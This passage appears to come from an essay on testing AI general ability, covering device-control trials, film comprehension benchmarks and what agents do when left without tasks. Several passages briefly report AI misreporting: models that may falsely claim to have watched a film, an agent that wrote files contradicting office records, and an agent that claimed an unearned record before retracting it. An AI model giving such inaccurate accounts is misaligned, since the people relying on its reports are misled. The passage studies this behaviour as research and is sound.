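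In less than a year, the model had taken over the part of the job that had previously stopped it. People still made the physical connection and could refuse a command, so it is hard to say how safely the model would have worked alone. Both studies were also small, with two teams on one day in the first and three trials of one model in the second, and the company was testing its own product. Even so, the difference between several hours and ten minutes is too large to dismiss as chance. As a device test, the second study covers detection, the protocol and some use, but the robot was a commercial product with plenty of information online, so it belongs among the documented devices.

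### When there is no manual

Given these results, one could object that the device test mainly measures how well a system looks things up. The notes that helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 so much were a kind of manual, and in Project Fetch the teams' main difficulty was finding the right instructions among the wrong ones. A model may also have learned the manual in training. Shah and colleagues switched off web access, yet some models could still program the tag and the radios, presumably because they had learned about such equipment from text. A system that identifies a device by a number and then copies a published program has shown that it can search and follow instructions, which may not be enough to show that it understands the physical world.

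Looking things up is not always enough, even for a documented device. The agent could not have learned from any manual which way that particular knob counted, or that the compass chip on the board was a clone. An agent has to notice when a device does not match its documentation, and then find out which to rely on. But most parts do behave as documented, so a system could score well by looking everything up and accepting a few failures.

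Undocumented devices are a better answer, because neither a search nor a good memory could supply the commands. An examiner could build one by programming an ordinary microcontroller to run a lamp and a small motor with an invented protocol. The agent would still benefit from knowing how engineers usually design protocols, but people who repair old equipment rely on the same kind of knowledge, and few people would attribute their success only to looking things up.

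Neither the four benchmarks nor Project Fetch used such a device, so the objection applies to much of the existing evidence. It is weaker against the device test itself, as long as the examiner chooses the device with the objection in mind. The main remaining shortcut would be to record the device's messages and play them back. The examiner can rule this out by asking for something that no recorded message would produce, such as a brightness that the lamp's remote control has no button for.

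## Watching a film and reporting on it

A film raises the same problem as a well-documented device, because a model may have learned about it in training. Reviews, plot summaries and fan discussions describe popular films almost scene by scene, so an examiner has to find out whether the system followed the film or had only read about it.

### How the wording changed

Marcus's 2014 proposal covered "any arbitrary TV program or YouTube video". His two sample questions, which he later repeated in Scientific American, were why Russia invaded Crimea and why Walter White, the drug-making chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad*, considered having his partner killed. Developers couldn't prepare for one particular programme because the test could use any of them, but anyone who follows the news could answer the question about Crimea without seeing the video. Marcus was aware of this danger and, according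 to Vice's *Forget the Turing Test We Need a Turing Championship*, also suggested in his column using films or books that nobody had yet summarised on the web.

In his 2022 letter to Musk, Marcus asked for an accurate account of a film, including the characters' conflicts and motivations. A system that can describe a short clip but can't connect scenes an hour apart would fail on a whole film. The accuracy requirement also rules out an account that merely sounds plausible. However, Marcus did not require the film to be new, so a system might have passed by repeating what people had written about a film such as *Casablanca*.

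The most detailed version comes from a December 2024 bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The film test is first on the list and has several new conditions.

| Condition | What it excludes | What could still get through |
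|---|---|---|
| The film is mainstream and new to the system | Remembering the film from training | Guessing from the genre, the cast or an earlier film in the series |
| No reviews or similar help | Looking up the plot during the test | Details from trailers and interviews |
| Follow the plot twists | Describing each scene without revising earlier conclusions | Waiting for a character to explain the twist |
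| Know when to laugh | Reporting events without noticing that they are funny | Reacting to the music or to a character's laughter |
| Summarise without spoilers | Retelling the whole plot | A summary too vague to give anything away |
| Make nothing up | Filling gaps with likely but false events | Saying very little |
| Explain how conflicts and motivations changed | Giving each character one fixed description | Describing the usual development for the genre |

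A system could avoid spoilers and made-up details by writing almost nothing, so the examiner also has to check what a summary leaves out. Avoiding spoilers also takes some understanding of other people, because the system has to work out what someone who hasn't seen the film would rather not know. None of the three wordings requires the system to choose to watch, so the examiner can start the film and ask the questions.

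### What it takes to follow a story

Someone can remember many lines from a film and still not know what happened in it. Psychologists call a person's mental picture of the events in a story a situation model. It includes who is involved, where and when things happen, and why, and people update it as the story goes on. Paritosh and Marcus (2016), in *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, similarly described comprehension as finding the meaning of a text "as a connected whole". They added that the connections can span long stretches of a story and depend on knowledge the story never states.

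In Steven Spielberg's *Jaws* (1975), a shark kills swimmers off the island of Amity. Fishermen catch a large tiger shark, and the mayor declares the danger over. Hooper, a marine biologist, cuts the shark open with Brody, the police chief, and finds no human remains. A viewer now has to stop believing that the killer is dead and remember that most of the islanders don't know what Hooper found. A viewer who misses either point can't make sense of the crowds on the beach a few scenes later.

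After Marcus's 2022 letter, a literary critic drew up trial questions about *Jaws* and considered which answers an examiner should accept. The questions range from what the film shows to what viewers can only interpret:

- **Mostly shown.** How many sharks die? Two, but a bare "two" doesn't reveal whether the viewer knows that the first was the wrong shark. How many people does the shark kill? Five, although viewers have to infer one death from a fisherman's wrecked boat and his body. The critic would have accepted an answer that left him out.
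- **Inferred.** Why does the mayor resist closing the beaches? The town lives on summer visitors. Why does a mother offer $3,000 for the shark? It killed her son. Did her reward work? "No" is correct, but a better answer would mention that it filled the harbour with boats and led to the false catch.
- **Open to interpretation.** Why did Quint become a shark hunter? He survived the sinking of a warship, the *Indianapolis*, and saw sharks kill many of the crew. This explains his hatred, but the same experience could have kept another man away from the sea for life. What does it mean for Brody that the islanders treat him as an outsider?

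Competent viewers will disagree most about the last group, but people also get simple facts wrong. The critic had recently written about *Jaws*, yet called Hooper "Cooper" and, in one question, described Brody as a native of Amity, although he moved there from New York. Professional reviews and online plot summaries contain errors too. An examiner who accepts only a perfect account demands more than most people could give. The critic recommended trying the questions on people first and giving their answers to the judges.

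### How a model takes in two hours of film

A film normally runs at 24 frames a second, so a two-hour film has 172,800 frames. A model usually receives only a small sample of them. Software picks frames at regular intervals and converts each one into tokens, the units in which a model handles text, pictures and sound. It may also include the soundtrack or just the subtitles.

Sampling a two-hour film at one frame per second gives 7,200 frames. If a character slips a letter into a drawer and the letter is visible for 0.4 seconds, at a random time relative to the samples, there is a 40 per cent chance that a sampled frame will show it. In general, when frames are T seconds apart, an event lasting d seconds has a d/T chance of appearing in one, and an event longer than T always appears at least once.

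Whole shots can also disappear. MIT Technology Review reports that an average film has over 198,000 frames and almost 2,000 shots, so an average shot lasts about four seconds.

| Frames sampled from a two-hour film | Time between frames | Chance of catching a 0.4-second event | Chance of catching a 4-second shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,200 | 1 second | 40% | 100% |
| 1,440 | 5 seconds | 8% | 80% |
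| 32 | 225 seconds | 0.2% | 2% |

Missing the moment when a character puts a letter in a drawer doesn't always matter, because another character may later find the letter or talk about it. But even a frame from that moment may not show whether the character is putting the letter in or taking it out.

Sampling more frames uses more tokens, and every model has a context window, which limits how many tokens it can take in at once. The number of tokens per frame depends on the model and the picture quality. At 100 tokens a frame, 7,200 frames take 720,000 tokens, and at 250 they take 1.8 million. Only the smaller total would fit in a context window of a million tokens. Dialogue takes far fewer tokens. *LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) used 94 recent films whose subtitles come to about 14,000 tokens per film.

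Because text is compact, developers often have one model describe the pictures in words and another answer questions from the descriptions. Shaar and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. Some models received a caption for every ten seconds of film, the subtitles, or both. Others received a frame every five seconds, with or without subtitles. The models did better with the frames than with text alone. One likely reason is that the captioning model selects details before anyone has asked a question. A caption such as "two men talk in a kitchen" may omit a glance that shows one of them is lying.

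Sound also provides information that frames and subtitles don't. In *Jaws*, a two-note theme often signals the real shark while the water still looks empty. The theme doesn't play when two boys frighten the bathers with a cardboard fin, which is a clue to an attentive listener that the fin is fake.

More material can also make a model's task harder. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (2025) describes Movie Facts and Fibs (MF²), a benchmark that tests whether models can tell true claims about a film from plausible false ones. Subtitles helped the models a lot, but the models struggled when the relevant pictures were scattered through a whole film. They improved significantly when the researchers gave them only the pictures that mattered for a claim. Some of their failures therefore came from not finding the relevant pictures, which a better way of searching the film might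 fix.

### Quizzes, juries and a guessing game

Three earlier projects tried to turn watching into a test. The first was MovieQA, which Makarand Tapaswi and colleagues introduced around the end of 2015. It had over 7,000 multiple-choice questions about some 300 films. The team collected plot summaries from Wikipedia, and people wrote roughly five questions per paragraph, each with one right and four wrong answers.

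This method was cheap, but the question writers worked from the summaries and did not have to watch the films. Their questions therefore cover whatever Wikipedia editors considered worth mentioning. One asks why Bruce is afraid of bats, which many people who know the Batman stories could answer without seeing the film. The simple programs of the time still did poorly. A modern language model has probably learned from the same Wikipedia articles, so the quiz would partly test its memory.

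In *Toward a Human-Level Video Understanding Intelligence* (2021), Heo, Lee and colleagues proposed a Video Turing Test. An AI system and four people, aged 4, 10, 14 and over 20, watched clips from a Korean television drama and answered 30 questions in five rounds. After each round, 16 jurors voted on which player was the AI. On average, 48.6 per cent chose correctly, compared with 20 per cent expected from random guessing, but in two of the rounds most jurors mistook a human for the AI.

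Adding video did not remove the main flaw of Turing's test, because a wrong answer can also look human. Asked what a man called Dokyung did in one scene, the AI answered that he was sitting on the ground, and the four-year-old said that he was looking at a woman called Haeyoung. Heo and colleagues marked both answers wrong. A system that made a small child's mistakes could fool the jury without following the story. The researchers also scored each player's answers separately, and those scores are better evidence of understanding than the votes.

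Paritosh and Marcus designed a guessing game to produce good questions for any story. It has three players, who can't talk to each other. The reader and the judge have seen the film, but the guesser has not. In each round, either the reader or the guesser asks a question, and both answer it. The judge sees the answers without names and tries to pick out the reader's. Afterwards the question and both answers go up on a board everyone can read, so the guesser gradually learns the story.

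In a game about *Jaws*, the guesser would start with no information about the film and might ask who dies. After enough rounds, the guesser would know about the mayor, the reward and the *Indianapolis*, and could infer much of the rest. The game ends when the judge can no longer do better than chance. By then, someone reading the questions and answers on the board should learn about as much as they would from watching the film. Paritosh and Marcus planned to combine the results of many games into one test.

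The guesser is a useful control because they show how well someone can do without the film. But the reader gains nothing from a question that the guesser can answer by inference, so as the game goes on, the reader has a reason to ask about trivia, such as the pattern on the mayor's jacket. Someone would still have to remove questions that an attentive viewer could easily get wrong.

### Scoring a system that has not seen the film

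The blind baseline is the machine version of the guesser. Suppose a model answers a share b of the questions correctly without the film and a share a with it. If watching never makes the model lose a correct answer, the film has supplied a − b out of the 1 − b that were missing. The corrected score is therefore

(a − b) / (1 − b).

A model that scores 85 per cent with the film and 60 per cent without it has a corrected score of 0.25/0.40, or 62.5 per cent. The correction leaves out the questions that the model could answer blind, although it might have understood those scenes too. It also becomes unreliable when the blind score, b, is high. If a model scores 95 per cent blind, one more correct answer out of a hundred with the film raises the corrected score by 20 percentage points.

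Models can score surprisingly high on widely used video benchmarks without seeing the video. *Video-Index* (2026) reports accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks with no video (blind), with a single frame and with 32 frames. The last column of the table gives those figures after the correction.

| Benchmark | No video | One frame | 32 frames | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 56.7% | 56.7% | 70.2% | 31% |
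| Video-MMMU | 56.2% | 59.2% | 70.5% | 33% |
| Video-TT | 40.0% | 40.0% | 60.7% | 35% |
| Video-MME-v2 | 29.3% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 10% |
| MMSI-Video-Bench | 28.7% | 30.7% | 28.3% | −1% |

Most of the correct answers behind a score of 70 per cent on Video-MME needed no video, so an uncorrected score reveals little about how well a model watches. The corrected scores don't show the most that a model can do, because 32 frames are a very small sample of a long video.

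A model can score well without watching the film by picking the most sensible option or by remembering the material. An examiner can separate the two by running the test first with only the questions and then with the title as well. If the score rises with the title, the model probably already knows something about the film. The examiner can also test people who have not seen the film to estimate how many questions can be answered by common sense.

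Questions can also give away parts of the story. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about why Charles didn't leave the scene right after murdering Meinike. Anyone who reads it learns that Charles killed Meinike, which may help with the next question. The examiner can avoid this by first asking what happened in the film, then asking the other questions one at a time.

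Another control is to show the system the wrong material. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), five people answered multiple-choice questions about short videos that the researchers had reordered, blanked out or swapped for unrelated ones without telling them. When the video was blank, they always chose the option that it did not provide the answer. The researchers concluded that the video-language models' failures on this test came from relying on shortcuts. A system that confidently describes a blank film would break Marcus and Brundage's rule against making things up.

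### Film questions in a definition of AGI

Marcus is also one of the many authors of Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, which breaks general intelligence down into ten abilities and gives each system a score out of 100. Answering questions about a long video or a film of up to three hours is worth one point. The paper gives four examples:

- In *Avengers: Infinity War*, was the dwarf on Nidavellir taller than Rocket Raccoon, and was he taller than Thor? (Yes to both.)
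- In *Wicked*, who took credit for levitating Nessarose? (Madame Morrible.)
- In *Star Wars*, what did Ben Kenobi say was Darth Vader's midi-chlorian count, a measure of his sensitivity to the Force? (The film doesn't mention it.)
- In *The Adventures of Mark Twain*, who is the main character of the oddly frightening scene, and what does he do with the animal? (Satan, and he squashes the cow.)

All four films came out before the paper, and people have written a great deal about them. A critic put the questions to a DeepSeek model that had neither the films nor a search engine. It answered the *Avengers* question correctly in two of three attempts, although the critic hadn't named the film. It got the *Wicked* question wrong all three times. For *Star Wars*, it gave the answer for a later film in the series, but corrected this once the film was specified. For the fourth film, it identified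 Satan every time but said the animal was a cat.

This informal trial had only a handful of attempts, but it showed that a model without eyes or ears could answer some of the questions. On the most interesting one, about *Star Wars*, a system that mixes up what it has read about the series will give a number, while someone who has just watched the film knows that nobody mentions one. But a model could also answer correctly without watching if it knows that midi-chlorians first appeared in a film made 22 years later.

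Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated contamination and advised examiners to rephrase questions or use similar ones. This helps if a model has memorised the wording of a question, but not if it has learned the plot from its training data. They meant the examples as illustrations and wrote that solving them would not show that a system had mastered the task.

The assessment also tests whether a system remembers a film later, separately from whether it can answer questions straight after seeing it. To test later memory, the examiner starts a new session and asks about the main conflict in a film watched the previous weekend. In 2025, GPT-5 scored zero on the whole group of long-term memory tasks that includes this one. In his wordings of the test, Marcus doesn't specify how soon the questions should follow the film, so a system that keeps the whole film in its context window could pass on the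 day and remember nothing a week later.

### Results on full-length films

Bamman and colleagues built a test on full-length films, with a human score and a blind baseline for comparison. They chose 61 popular Hollywood sound films that are probably out of copyright, because film companies often object when researchers share protected material. Seven of the researchers watched the films and wrote 779 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions cover the order of events, plot, characters, setting, perspective, symbolism, the portrayal of social groups, and objects. Some need close attention to the picture, such as one that asks where the camera is when the reporter Hildy enters a room to interview a prisoner in *His Girl Friday*.

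Given only the film's title, its year and the question, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 39.4 per cent correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 40.7 per cent and GPT-5.5 38.8 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers then removed questions until the score without the film was about 25 per cent, which left 628 questions. Many models without access to the soundtrack did little better than chance on these. The best score was 61.1 per cent, from a system that used both sound and pictures.

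With a blind score of 25 per cent, the corrected score is 36.1/75, or about 48 per cent. The true figure may be slightly lower, because the researchers used the models' answers to decide which questions to remove. They would have removed some questions the models had guessed correctly along with those they remembered, so the models might score slightly above 25 per cent in a second blind run.

For comparison, members of the team answered 133 questions about ten of the films and got 82.0 per cent right. They had not written the questions they answered, and they could go back to the film as often as they liked. The questions they got wrong included some with more than one defensible answer and some about scenes that are easy to miss. A model could therefore reach the human level while getting nearly a fifth of the questions wrong. The people and the models did not answer the same set of questions,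 so the gap of 21 percentage points between them is only approximate, but it is large enough to suggest a real difference.

MF² has more than 850 pairs of true and false claims about over 50 films. All 22 models tested did substantially worse than people. Bamman and colleagues report that on this kind of task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.3 per cent when given only the film's title and release date, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The films in MF² have open licences, so a model can have information about films that are not current blockbusters.

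People do much better when the answers are plainly visible. *Perception Test 2025* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions about videos of walks lasting an hour or more. People answered 99.6 per cent correctly, while random guessing gives 20.3 per cent. The organisers described the improvement over the previous year as impressive. Two entries had Gemini 2.5 Pro write captions for short segments and then reason about them. But this part of the challenge is very small, with only three videos and eleven questions for practice. A walk also has no plot, so a system could do well by noting what appears when, without working out anyone's motives.

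### What characters believe

Shaar and colleagues' questions come closest to the open-ended ones Marcus had in mind. They wanted questions that no single scene could answer, so they asked about what characters believe, which depends on everything they have seen and heard. In *Deadpool & Wolverine* (2024), Wade promises Logan at 35 minutes that an agency can repair his ruined world. At 61 minutes Wade admits he isn't sure it can, and at 112 minutes Logan sees the agency refuse to change his past. An explanation of how Logan's trust in Wade develops has to draw on all three scenes and recognize that his early trust rested on a false belief.

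The dataset contains 6,327 such questions. Each comes with a list of claims that a complete answer should make, called core claims, and some background claims that it may leave out but must not contradict. A language model checks each answer against the list and calculates two scores:

- Recall is the share of the core claims that the answer makes.
- Precision is the number of listed claims that the answer makes, divided by the number that it either makes or contradicts.

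If a question has four core claims and the answer makes two of them without contradicting anything, its recall is 50 per cent and its precision is 100 per cent.

Precision in this sense does not penalize invented events unless they contradict a claim on the list. An answer could add a car chase that never happened and keep the same score. The benchmark tests much of what Marcus and Brundage asked for, but not the rule against making things up. It also does not cover spoiler-free summaries or knowing when to laugh.

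Shaar and colleagues tested four families of open-source models. Even with the screenplay, the models' answers were far from complete, and the best model without it recalled barely half as much. The main problem was omission, which is hard to interpret. A model may leave out Wade's admission because it missed the scene, or because it treated a shorter answer as sufficient. The incomplete answers from models with the screenplay suggest that missing scenes isn't the only cause. The examiner could check by asking a follow-up question about the missing point.

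The answer lists also have faults. Language models wrote the questions and claims from screenplays, which directors don't always follow, so even a model that watched the film perfectly might contradict the script and lose marks. Two people checked 150 of the questions. Both wanted to keep 83.3 per cent of them, and both judged 80.4 per cent of the claims factually supported.

### Films that nobody has reviewed yet

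For this dataset, Shaar and colleagues chose 94 films released in 2023 or later to reduce the risk that models' training data already covered them. But they tested models such as Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, which came out in 2026. People had up to three years to discuss the films online before then, so the training data may still include text about them.

Researchers can also use obscure films, which language models are unlikely to have read much about. The test set in *Long Story Short* (2024) has 979 questions about 95 such films, all of them shorts. The films last 12.7 minutes on average, so a model has far less to connect than in a feature film. Many of them would also fail Marcus and Brundage's condition that the film be mainstream.

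Copyright makes the choice of film harder. Researchers can't share new films, so others have trouble checking their results, and people have been writing for decades about the old films that can be shared freely. This may be why no published trial appears to have tested leading models on mainstream films released after the models' training ended, with human viewers and a blind run for comparison. Such a trial would also have to include commercial models with sound, since the tests on recent films used only open-source models.

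An examiner could run the trial in the week a film opens. The system would first get the title, the cast and the trailer, with no web access, and answer as many questions as it could. It would then watch the film and answer the same questions again. The first round is necessary even for a new film because mainstream films follow conventions, so a system that has never seen a particular romantic comedy can still guess that the couple will quarrel and make up. The examiner would learn more from questions about a twist, or about the point where the film departs from its genre, because the conventional guess would be wrong.

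## Acting without being asked

In a trial like that, the examiner picks the film, starts it and asks the questions. Some people think the system should act unprompted, which would require it to decide to watch something, choose what to watch, and judge the result worth reporting. A system can follow a plot without making these choices, so the unprompted version also tests what a system tends to do when nobody directs it.

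### Ability and inclination

To pass the unprompted film test, a system has to watch a film, report on it and get the report right. Its chance of passing is therefore

P(pass) = P(watches) × P(reports, if it has watched) × P(is accurate, if it reports).

Suppose a system gives an accurate account of 80 per cent of films when asked. Left alone, it watches a film in 10 per cent of runs and reports on half of those. It will pass the unprompted test in only 4 per cent of runs. An examiner who saw only that figure would badly underestimate how well the system follows films.

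A system that never watches films unprompted has shown a lack of inclination, but it may still be able to understand them, just as many people who can follow a film spend their free time on other things. If an examiner leaves the system alone 20 times and it never watches a film, its true rate of unprompted watching is probably below 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, but those runs don't show what it would do if asked. Nor does watching establish understanding, since a system could play films all day and understand none of them.

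The examiner should run the unprompted version of the test before the prompted one, because a direct request would suggest to the system that the examiner is interested in films.

### Degrees of prompting

Between a direct request and no request at all there are several intermediate cases.

| Degree | Example | What the system still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | "Watch this film and say what happens in it" | How to watch and what to include |
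| Standing role | "Keep up with new films" | Which films, when, and what to report |
| Free time with films available | "The afternoon is yours", with a folder of films | Whether to watch anything at all |
| Running loop with no stated goal | A harness that keeps restarting the model | What to do, if anything |

A machine whose standing role is to report on films has still been asked for reports, even if nobody requests one on a particular film. If the machine is instead given free time, a folder of films is a hint to watch them, especially if nothing else is available. The examiner can weaken the hint by adding music, puzzles and unfinished work.

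Even the loop involves some prompting. A language model produces output only in response to an input, so an agent that is "left alone" receives some text each time it runs. Someone also chose its tools and usually wrote instructions explaining that it is in a loop. If the harness sends "continue" whenever the agent stops, the agent may reasonably treat that as an instruction to keep busy. "Unprompted" can therefore mean only that nobody asked for that particular action. The examiner should publish everything the system was told so that others can judge how strong the hints were.

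### The built-in-habit dilemma

Testing whether a system watches films in its free time doesn't seem to reveal much about the system. If its developers trained it to do that, it is following an instruction they gave earlier. If they didn't, there seems to be no reason to expect it to watch films, because a program doesn't get bored unless something in how it was made gave it that tendency.

One reply is that human curiosity also has causes. Evolution made people curious, and their upbringing shaped what they are curious about. Yet we wouldn't normally say that a woman who goes to the cinema is obeying her genes or her parents.

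This reply works for some systems but not others. Evolution gave people broad interests, such as curiosity about what other people are doing, and films happen to satisfy them. It cannot have given people a specific habit of watching films, which have existed for little more than a century. A system trained to open a video file whenever it is idle has no such broad interests.

An examiner can test whether a system has a general interest in stories or only a narrow habit of playing films by changing what is available. If radio plays replace the films, a system with the general interest should try them, while one with the narrow habit may do nothing or play a blank video to the end. Abandoning a film it already knew, or watching a sequel to settle a question the first film left open, would also be good signs. As with a component added for one task, the significance of the behaviour depends on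 how much of it the designers worked out in advance.

The dilemma also leaves out inclinations that nobody intended. A language model learns from human writing, some of it about people choosing and watching films, and it may pick up the inclination to do the same. But it may learn only how people talk about films, and falsely claim to have watched one. The examiner should check the harness's records to see whether the model opened the file.

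### Curiosity as a reward

Some researchers have tried to build in a broad curiosity on purpose. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number called a reward after it acts, and training gradually changes the program so that it earns more. The reward usually comes from a task, such as points in a game. A curiosity reward depends on the program's own predictions. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, cite work on such rewards from as early as 1991, and mention two common kinds:

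- **Prediction error.** The program predicts what it will see next, and the reward is its error: r = (observation − prediction)<sup>2</sup>.
- **Learning progress.** The reward is the amount by which its predictions have improved: r = earlier error − later error.

Rewarding a program for prediction error has a flaw often called the noisy-TV problem. Suppose the program can watch either a film or random static, and each dot on the screen is black (0) or white (1). With static, its best prediction is 0.5 for every dot, so its squared error is always 0.25. With the film, its error may start at 0.25 but fall to 0.05 as it learns how the pictures change. A program rewarded for its errors will therefore end up watching static indefinitely.

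Rewarding learning progress avoids this trap. The program earns a total reward of 0.20 from the film and nothing from the static, because it never gets better at predicting the static. Once it has learned what it can from the film, the reward stops and it moves on. But the program needs a reliable measure of its error at two different times, and chance variation can look like progress. It might also stop watching a mystery film whose clues make no sense until the last scene.

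Other programs set their own goals. They attempt each goal, check whether they succeeded, and use the result to choose the next one. Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, uses a language model to generate suitable goals as it plays and saves the code for each skill that works. Cloos and colleagues point out that people still design the signal or procedure that defines progress in all these approaches.

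*Look Before You Leap* (2026) defines "autonomous exploration" as gathering information without an assigned task. The agent has a fixed number of actions to find out how its surroundings work, then summarises what it has learned. It chooses each action, but the researchers decide that it will explore and for how long. *Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025) proposes societies of agents with no external rewards, but their designers would still have to supply the curiosity that drives them.

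### The Tong test

The closest published proposal to the unprompted condition is the Tong test, named after the Chinese word for "general". In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) propose evaluating AI systems in virtual homes and similar places, where they deal with objects and people. One of the five features they require of a general intelligence is "self-driven task generation", meaning the system works out what to do without detailed instructions. They argue that developers of a household robot cannot anticipate everything, so the robot should respond to a crying baby even if nobody trained it to.

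In one example from Peng and colleagues, a cup stands dangerously close to the edge of a table, and nobody tells the system to do anything about it. If the system moves the cup to a safer place, they take this as a sign that it values safety. They think values drive self-chosen actions, and they rank values in five levels, from survival needs to the good of a group.

They define a task as a pair (φ<sub>initial</sub>, φ<sub>target</sub>), where each term is a set of possible states of the world. Here, the initial set contains the states in which the cup is near the edge, and the target set contains those in which it is safe. The examiner has a target in mind but doesn't tell the system, so the test has a right answer that the system must find for itself. Nothing is wrong with a room in which nobody is watching a film, so it is harder to criticise a robot for ignoring the film than for ignoring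 the cup.

Even a robot's response to the cup is hard to interpret. A robot may leave the cup because it didn't notice it, doesn't care or thinks it shouldn't touch the owner's things. A robot that moves the cup may be following a simple rule about objects near edges. The examiner could test for such a rule by putting a glued-down cup or a pencil near the edge, since neither needs to be moved.

Peng and colleagues report no results. The NESS's *Tong Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a blog post on their proposal, notes that the proposal is not quite an operational test. The post also argues that examiners need to know how a system works, because a powerful enough imitator could pass any such test. According to the post, a machine's grasp of other minds would be compelling if it emerged without training to mimic that ability, which is one side of the built-in-habit dilemma.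 In practice, tests in virtual homes often specify the task. *TongSIM* (2025), a paper on a simulator, describes models setting tables and preparing luggage, but researchers gave them each goal in words.

### Eighteen runs without a task

Researchers have also left language-model agents without a task to see what they would do. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, with instructions that included "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run had ten cycles, and the agent's final output in one cycle became a note to itself for the next. The agent could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who normally only replied.

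Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns: the agent gave itself a project, ran experiments on its own behaviour, or wrote philosophy about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
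| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One o3 agent designed an ant-inspired algorithm, wrote a program to test it, and checked the code for mistakes, although it could not run the program. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. Instead, it read its own notes and treated the failed prediction as an exciting result.

The set-up probably encouraged some of this. The instructions described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. They also explained its cycles and memory, and it had little else to examine, so it is not surprising that 11 of the 18 agents studied themselves. Szeider used settings that make most of the models' choices less random, which may explain some of the agreement between runs of the same model, though Grok 4 varied even at the least random setting. Szeider thinks the patterns most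 likely come from training on human writing and does not take them as evidence of self-awareness. Three runs per model are enough to show that the models differ, but too few to measure how often each model behaves in a given way.

### Reading without acting

In a much larger experiment, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026, *Read and Ignore*) built four sets of office files for agents to work on, covering a city budget, hospital staffing, a college course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways. The files contained problems that nobody mentioned to the agents, such as reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the records. The files changed only when the agent changed them, so an agent could not be reacting to a new message or deadline.

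In 1,800 runs, ten models worked under three open-ended instructions, such as "Do what you want". In another 600 runs, they had to write a short summary of the files. Kozachek and Srivastava later added an instruction that pointed to the files without naming a task. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent read the office records and the share in which it produced a file or set itself a task.

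| Instruction | Read the records | Produced something |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing" (nine of the models) | 90% | 19% |
| Write a short summary of the files | 50.0% | 86.0% |

Without a request, the agents nearly always looked at the material but rarely did anything with it. The equivalent in a film test would be watching the whole film and telling nobody about it. An explicit request made a large difference, while pointing the agents to the files made almost none. When asked, GPT-4.1-mini finished the summary within a few steps, but under the open-ended instructions it produced something in only 0.6 per cent of runs.

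The agents had often noticed the problems. Under the open-ended instructions, nine of the models mentioned at least one problem in 72 per cent of runs but worked on a problem in only 4.3 per cent. An examiner who looked only at their actions would wrongly conclude that they had missed the problems in most runs.

The comparison between 18.7 and 86 per cent shows only that the agents could produce a file on request. Writing a short summary is much easier than fixing a budget, so they may not have been able to do the work they ignored. They also had no way to send a message, and in 32.4 per cent of the open-ended runs they stated that they needed an instruction. Some of them might have done more if they could have asked a person.

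Most of the models were small or dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may show more initiative. Kozachek and Srivastava tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 only with the instruction to look at the files, and it worked on at least one problem in 87 per cent of its runs, compared with 3.1 per cent for the other nine models. But in 35 per cent of its runs, it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. A model that produces a lot may still produce nothing useful. Apertus-8B was the most productive under the open-ended instructions, at 90 per cent of runs, but in about half of its runs it wrote only generic text.

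### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos and colleagues got much livelier behaviour from a newer model. They put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received text descriptions of the island and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Each ran for 30 hours with no assigned task.

The agents built towers, climbed hills and invented sports. One used the ring as a basketball hoop and set up cubes as bowling pins. Another drew a different figure with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions. One claimed a record of 50 juggling catches, found that the cube had never really left its grasp, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Cloos and colleagues argue that such behaviour has the outward signs of play but leave open whether the agents enjoyed it.

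The set-up encouraged activity. Each agent received a file with the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." Whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message prompted it to continue with whatever it wanted to do. The harness also restarted the agents every hour, because in earlier trials they had become less active after a few hours and often fallen into idle loops. These runs therefore cannot show that the model is curious by default. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file, but their account of play is based mainly on runs that included it.

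Still, the instructions did not mention towers, bowling or any other activity. Six agents discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it in the middle of a jump. The designers didn't know this, because an AI coding tool had added the rule when it wrote the island's program. When the researchers erased the trick from one agent's notes, that agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the highest hill. The designers had built in a disposition to explore, but the agents found the trick themselves. This supports the comparison with human curiosity better than a trained habit of watching films would.

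### Free weeks in the AI Village

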